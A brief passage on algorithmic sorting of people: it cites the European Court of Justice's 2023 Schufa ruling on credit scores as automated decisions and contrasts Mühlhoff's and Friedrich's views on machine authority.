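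Sorting people means judging them, often without their knowing who did it. In one such case, Schufa, the German credit agency, argued that it only calculated a score and that the bank made the decision. The European Court of Justice ruled in December 2023 that calculating the score already counts as an automated decision if the bank relies on it heavily. Otherwise the applicant could have been left without an explanation, because the agency would not have counted as deciding anything and the bank couldn't explain the score.

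Mühlhoff and Friedrich can agree that a fluent or precise output doesn't deserve authority just because a computer produced it. But a machine that understood people would resolve Friedrich's objection and not Mühlhoff's, because it could sort people even more effectively for whoever controlled it.
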